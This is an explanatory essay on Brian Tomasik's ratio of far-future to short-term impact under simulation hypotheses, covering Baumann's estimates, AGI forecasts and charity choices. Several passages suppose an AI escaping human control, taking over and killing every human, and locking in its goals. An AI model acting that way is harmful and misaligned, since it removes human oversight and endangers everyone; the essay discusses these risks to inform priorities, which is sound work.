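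Tomasik finds it intuitively wrong to discount duplicates. He cites Bostrom's argument that if the universe is infinite, every possible human brain state probably exists somewhere whatever we do, so discounting duplicates would imply that we could never cause any pain or pleasure. His more useful reply is that the simulations probably wouldn't be exact duplicates. Simulators would have little reason to rerun exactly the same history, and brains can differ slightly and still make the same decisions. A being can therefore count as your copy for decision-making without having exactly the same experiences. A critic could extend the discount to near-duplicates, but would then have to say that the same horrible death is less bad when it happens to two very similar twins than to two very different people.

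A simulation might also contain only a few people in a small area, like Hanson's party. Tomasik coined the word "solipsish" for such simulations. The computing power needed for one simulation of all humanity could instead run about seven billion simulations with a single mind in each. F leaves solipsish simulations out, and your copies in them have no far future to influence, so these simulations don't change L/S for a given F. They do increase the value of helping yourself and the people close to you. Tomasik calls this possibly the first good justification for giving slightly more moral weight to those nearby.

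Tomasik says the possibility that you alone are simulated reduces the expected value of helping others only slightly, because a civilization that simulates only you is probably much rarer than one that simulates many kinds of people. It may also be hard to fake your friends convincingly without simulating them, and their friends in turn, so simulating everyone might be easier. Wild animals are less likely to be simulated in detail. Simulators might use a crude model of the soil or reuse results from earlier runs, in which case covering soil with gravel would not spare any animals from suffering. Tomasik supposes that there might be 5 or 20 times as many simulations without animals as with them, and says that helping animals remains very important unless the ratio is many orders of magnitude higher.

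Tomasik also worries that using gravel might lead simulators to run more Earths, because each simulation would need less computing with fewer insects. If a 10% cut in wildlife led to 10% more simulated Earths, it would prevent hardly any suffering. He thinks the increase would probably be smaller, because much of the computing may go to weather, water and rock. If living things take up only 1% of the computing, halving them saves 0.5%. More humane slaughter of farm animals largely avoids the problem, since it prevents suffering without noticeably reducing the computing each simulation needs.

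### Baumann's much smaller ratio

Tobias Baumann, who writes about how to reduce future suffering and has discussed these questions with Tomasik, accepts most of this reasoning. He makes decisions as if choosing for all his copies, and he thinks something like Hanson's leverage penalty may be right. But he disagrees with Tomasik about how much easier it is to reduce suffering now than in the far future, because most interventions affect wild animals in chaotic ways. Reducing their habitat is the exception, and Baumann rules it out for the sake of cooperation with other people. If short-term suffering is nearly as hard to reduce as future suffering, D should be much closer to 1 than Tomasik's 10^-3, which strengthens the case for working on the far future.

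Baumann also appeals to Occam's razor. We appear to be able to influence an enormous future, and he would rather take that at face value than revise his whole picture of the world because of clever arguments about observers. He admits that this heuristic is crude. It also applies awkwardly to simulations, since they follow from fairly ordinary assumptions about computers and what people might do with them.

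Baumann's ratio is far lower than Tomasik's, although one would expect these views to make it higher. He estimates that 92% of expected suffering lies in the far future, which he defines as more than about a thousand years away, counted separately for each copy. That makes the far future's share about eleven times the near term's. He also estimates that far-future effects account for 90% of the difference a typical altruist's project makes to expected suffering, a ratio of nine to one. Overall, he judges that the far future matters more than the near term by at most an order of magnitude.

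Baumann's 92% compares only amounts of suffering, not how hard that suffering is to reduce. The corresponding figure in Tomasik's calculation is T/F, which is 10^10. They therefore differ by a factor of about a billion on how much suffering there is to influence in the far future relative to the present. They differ by a factor of about a thousand, in the opposite direction, on how hard it is to influence. Baumann doesn't derive his percentages, so it's unclear whether he expects far more simulations than Tomasik, much milder experiences in the far future, or a smaller future.

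## How to apply the result to work on AI

Artificial intelligence affects both sides of Tomasik's ratio. He expects superintelligences, AI systems far more capable than any human, to produce most of the experience in the far future and to run the simulated Earths. AI also affects the discount D, which partly reflects the chance that today's values won't survive the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do roughly any intellectual work that people can.

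A ratio of ten million to one seems to favour work on AI, but much depends on the work's purpose. Some projects aim to prevent human extinction, while others aim to influence the values or behaviour of the AI that colonizes space, whether or not humans survive. Work on AI can also help people alive now, and that benefit belongs on the short-term side of the ratio.

### Preventing extinction and shaping AI

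D includes a factor of 0.01 to account for influence that doesn't last. Survival is less vulnerable to drift than changed values are, so someone who wants to prevent extinction might drop this factor, which would raise L/S to 10^9.

One reason to keep some of that factor is a worry that Tarsney (2020), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, calls "Weak Attractors". We might make a good state of the world much more likely a century from now and still hardly change its probability a million years from now. One of his examples of such a state is the continued existence of the human species, which may survive one disaster and die out in the next.

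Tomasik's own objection to preventing extinction is that it makes space colonization, and the suffering that might come with it, more likely. His companion essay on the Reducing Suffering site therefore doesn't count preventing biological, nanotechnological or asteroid disasters as the kind of far-future work he supports. In his view, L could be negative for a programme to detect asteroids, and a high ratio would then mean only that the harm was large.

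Tomasik treats AI risk separately from risks like asteroid strikes. If an asteroid killed everyone, nobody from Earth would colonize space, but an AI that escaped human control probably would. Work against that risk therefore mainly changes who colonizes space and what they do there, and he thinks it "reasonably likely" that such work reduces suffering on balance. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper about priorities for people who care about the long term, similarly holds that an AI takeover could kill every human without ending the civilization that humans began, though it doesn't share his focus on suffering.

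If that is right, most work on AI risk doesn't qualify for the milder discount. Like Tomasik's campaign against simulated ecosystems, it tries to change the values or conduct of whatever colonizes space, and later changes can undo its effects.

### How near AGI changes the discount

Part of Tomasik's factor of 0.01 accounts for the generations that might pass before AGI. In the Reducing Suffering essay, he wrote that humanity was waking up to AI "many decades in advance" of the most serious problems, but current forecasts leave less time.

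In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, which studies how soon advanced AI will arrive. They all think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

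Their main evidence is an estimate that the AI company Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, made the estimate and guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even with their most aggressive model, the forecasters had put the chance of such a large effect by November at less than 4%. They published quickly and warn of possible modelling errors, but they think these are very unlikely to overturn their main conclusions.

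The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, has much later dates. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, had a median of 2047.

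The panel answered in April and May, before METR's estimate, and was probably too cautious about a nearer-term question. It predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would manage software tasks of three to four hours with 80% reliability. Before the survey closed, a model had already reached three hours and six minutes. Mowshowitz (2026) reports later forecasts in *Quickly, There's No Time*, including one from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, though Mowshowitz also reports many sceptics.

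Even 2065 is less than 40 years away, which leaves time for only one or two more generations. If the AI Futures Project is right, there won't be another generation before AGI. Raising Tomasik's factor of 0.01 to 0.1 would make L/S 10^8, and removing the factor would make L/S 10^9.

Those increases are probably too large if the only change is that AGI arrives sooner. The 0.01 also covers the chance that AGI won't adopt human values and the chance that its goals will drift afterwards. Tomasik doesn't say how much each contributes. If all three contributed equally, each would be a factor of about 0.22, and removing only the factor for the generations before AGI would raise L/S to about 5 × 10^7.

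What happens after AGI therefore matters more than exactly when it arrives. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives reasons to expect less drift than Tomasik expects. An AI that enforced a constitution could make exact copies of itself, store backups in many places and reload the originals to check that its goals hadn't changed. Settled star systems might also be easy to defend, so the first division of space could last indefinitely. According to the paper, values or institutions are at least as likely to become permanent in this way this century as humanity is to go extinct.

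But making values permanent helps a campaigner only if they are the values the campaign spread. Developers could give an AI the wrong goals, which it could then preserve perfectly.

Nearer AGI could also make D smaller for other reasons. There is less time to learn which actions help, so the factor of 0.1 for knowing whether an action does good or harm may be too high. One more person also has less influence when many others are already working on AI. Tomasik thought the work had become much less urgent since late 2014 because Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had greatly increased interest in AI. He cited the $10 million that Elon Musk gave to the Future of Life Institute in January 2015, and guessed that this might be more than all the donations that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older AI safety group, had received in the previous decade.

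### Why simulators might choose this period

If simulators are especially interested in the years before AGI, F is higher, which favours helping now. To estimate F, Tomasik assumes that only 1% of ancestor simulations show a planet about to colonize space. If all of them did, F would be 10^-4 and L/S would fall a hundredfold. This drop could cancel even the largest increase in D considered above.

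| Change to Tomasik's inputs | D | F | L/S |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^-3 | 10^-6 | 10^7 |
| Factor for lasting influence raised to 0.1 | 10^-2 | 10^-6 | 10^8 |
| Factor for lasting influence removed | 10^-1 | 10^-6 | 10^9 |
| Factor removed, and all ancestor simulations show our period | 10^-1 | 10^-4 | 10^7 |

The forum post *Our Reality* suggests why simulators might concentrate on this period. It argues that we probably live in a simulation run by a "paperclip maximizer", an AI that pursues some arbitrary goal and is indifferent to everything else. As it expanded through space, such an AI would want to know what rival AIs it might meet. It could find out by simulating many species until they build a superintelligence. It would then stop or reset each simulation, because a simulated superintelligence might be dangerous.

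One commenter replied that engineers don't simulate cars molecule by molecule, and that simulating the Earth down to its butterflies would be just as wasteful. A simplified model, perhaps with no conscious beings in it, might predict well enough what kind of AI humans would create. Another commenter thought the simulators might need to simulate little more than the brains of the people directly involved in building AGI. Neither kind of simulation would contain insects or malaria patients to help, and neither would raise F, which includes only detailed simulations of whole planets.

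A simulation that stops when AGI arrives also limits how much good short-term help can do. Suppose a simulation starts in 1950 and stops in 2030. Someone who acts at the end of 2026 can affect only about three of its 80 years, or about 4% of its experience if every year contains the same amount. If all simulations were like this, short-term help would lose about 96% of its value, and L/S would be about 25 times higher. Help that works immediately would lose less than help that takes decades to have an effect. Preventing a painful death this year would still be worthwhile, but a child saved from malaria might have only three more years to live.

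Work on AI might also matter inside a short simulation, because the simulators could learn from the result. In the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik considers the general idea that we could influence the far future by informing our simulators. He finds it weak because we don't know what we should want them to learn, and their values may be opposed to ours. He also compares one simulation among many to a single response in a survey of 5,000 people. That comparison is less convincing for someone who chooses for all their copies, since the copies would all give the same response, but it's still unclear which response would do any good.

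### AI safety as help for people alive now

If AI might kill everyone within a few years, preventing that also helps people in the short term. About eight billion people are alive today, so reducing the probability of their deaths by one in a million saves 8,000 lives in expectation. At Greaves and MacAskill's figure of $4,000 per life, bednets would save as many people for $32 million. An AI safety project that achieved the same reduction for less would be better than bednets, even ignoring future generations. It is hard to know whether any project can do this.

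If a simulated Earth stops when AGI arrives, bednets do more good there than safety work. They protect people until the simulation stops, while safety work saves nobody because the simulated people's lives end then anyway. Safety work saves people only on Earths that continue for long enough after AGI arrives, which include the real one and perhaps some of the simulated ones.

L/S compares two kinds of benefit, but one project can have both. An AI safety project, for example, might save people now and also improve the far future. Short-term charities have side effects on the far future too. For this reason, Tomasik thinks in the Reducing Suffering essay that far-future charities are probably not even thousands of times better than short-term ones. This doesn't contradict his ratio of ten million to one, because the formula leaves those side effects out.

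### Which short-term help is safest

Tomasik's worry about freeing the simulators' computing power affects which short-term help to choose. The danger is greatest if simulating minds uses nearly all the computing power and the simulators spend everything they save on more Earths. In his example, each simulated Earth has 10,000 sent-years of wild-animal experience for every human sent-year. Removing 90% of the animals would let the simulators run almost ten times as many Earths, so total wild-animal experience would fall by less than 0.1%.

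The outcome is better if simulators don't add so many simulations when each one takes less computing. Suppose less habitat means each simulation takes 10% less computing, and the simulators run only 5% more of them. The total amount of animal experience then falls by about 5.5%. Simulators who want to answer a scientific question may not run any more once they have enough data. They might use the spare computing for something else, which could involve less suffering than wild animals endure, or more if it included very intense experiences.

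Reducing habitat is therefore riskier than making slaughter more humane. Improving conditions for farmed chickens should also have almost no effect on how much computation a simulation needs, if the number of chickens stays about the same.

Monitoring wild animals to help them has a different problem, because simulators might have to model the animals in more detail if people watch them closely. Tomasik supposes a 50% chance that simulators already model the animals in that much detail, in which case monitoring might reduce the animals' suffering by 10%. He also supposes a 5% chance that monitoring would turn crude models into animals that suffer, adding 90% of the usual amount. The expected benefit is 5% of the usual suffering and the expected harm is 4.5%, so the two almost cancel. He has no idea whether the numbers are reasonable.

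### What Tomasik and one of his readers chose

Tomasik favours a mix of short-term work, far-future work and research into questions like this one. He acknowledges in the Center on Long-Term Risk essay that someone who simply maximized expected value might prefer mostly far-future work. He also thinks more research on the choice would be very valuable. He points out that nobody would have discovered arguments like his without thinking about the far future.

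In the Reducing Suffering essay, Tomasik says he needs to give at least about 40% of his resources to short-term efforts. He supports the Humane Slaughter Association for the present and the Foundational Research Institute for the far future. He describes himself as having two sets of values. Under one he is willing to maximize expected value, and under the other he can't ignore torture-level suffering happening now. The 40% reflects this split rather than the formula. He would rather admit this than persuade himself that the case for the far future is weaker than it is.

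The participant in the online discussion who thought F should be far below 10^-6 took the argument as a reason to focus more on near-term benefits, such as those of corporate campaigns for chicken welfare, but said that people should weigh it together with many other arguments. They still gave all their donations to the Long-Term Future Fund, which they described as essentially funding AI safety work. That is consistent with their view of F, since the far future keeps nearly all its advantage if F is close to E/N. Another participant wanted the fund to support efforts to slow AI down, because they thought safety research would not have enough time to succeed.
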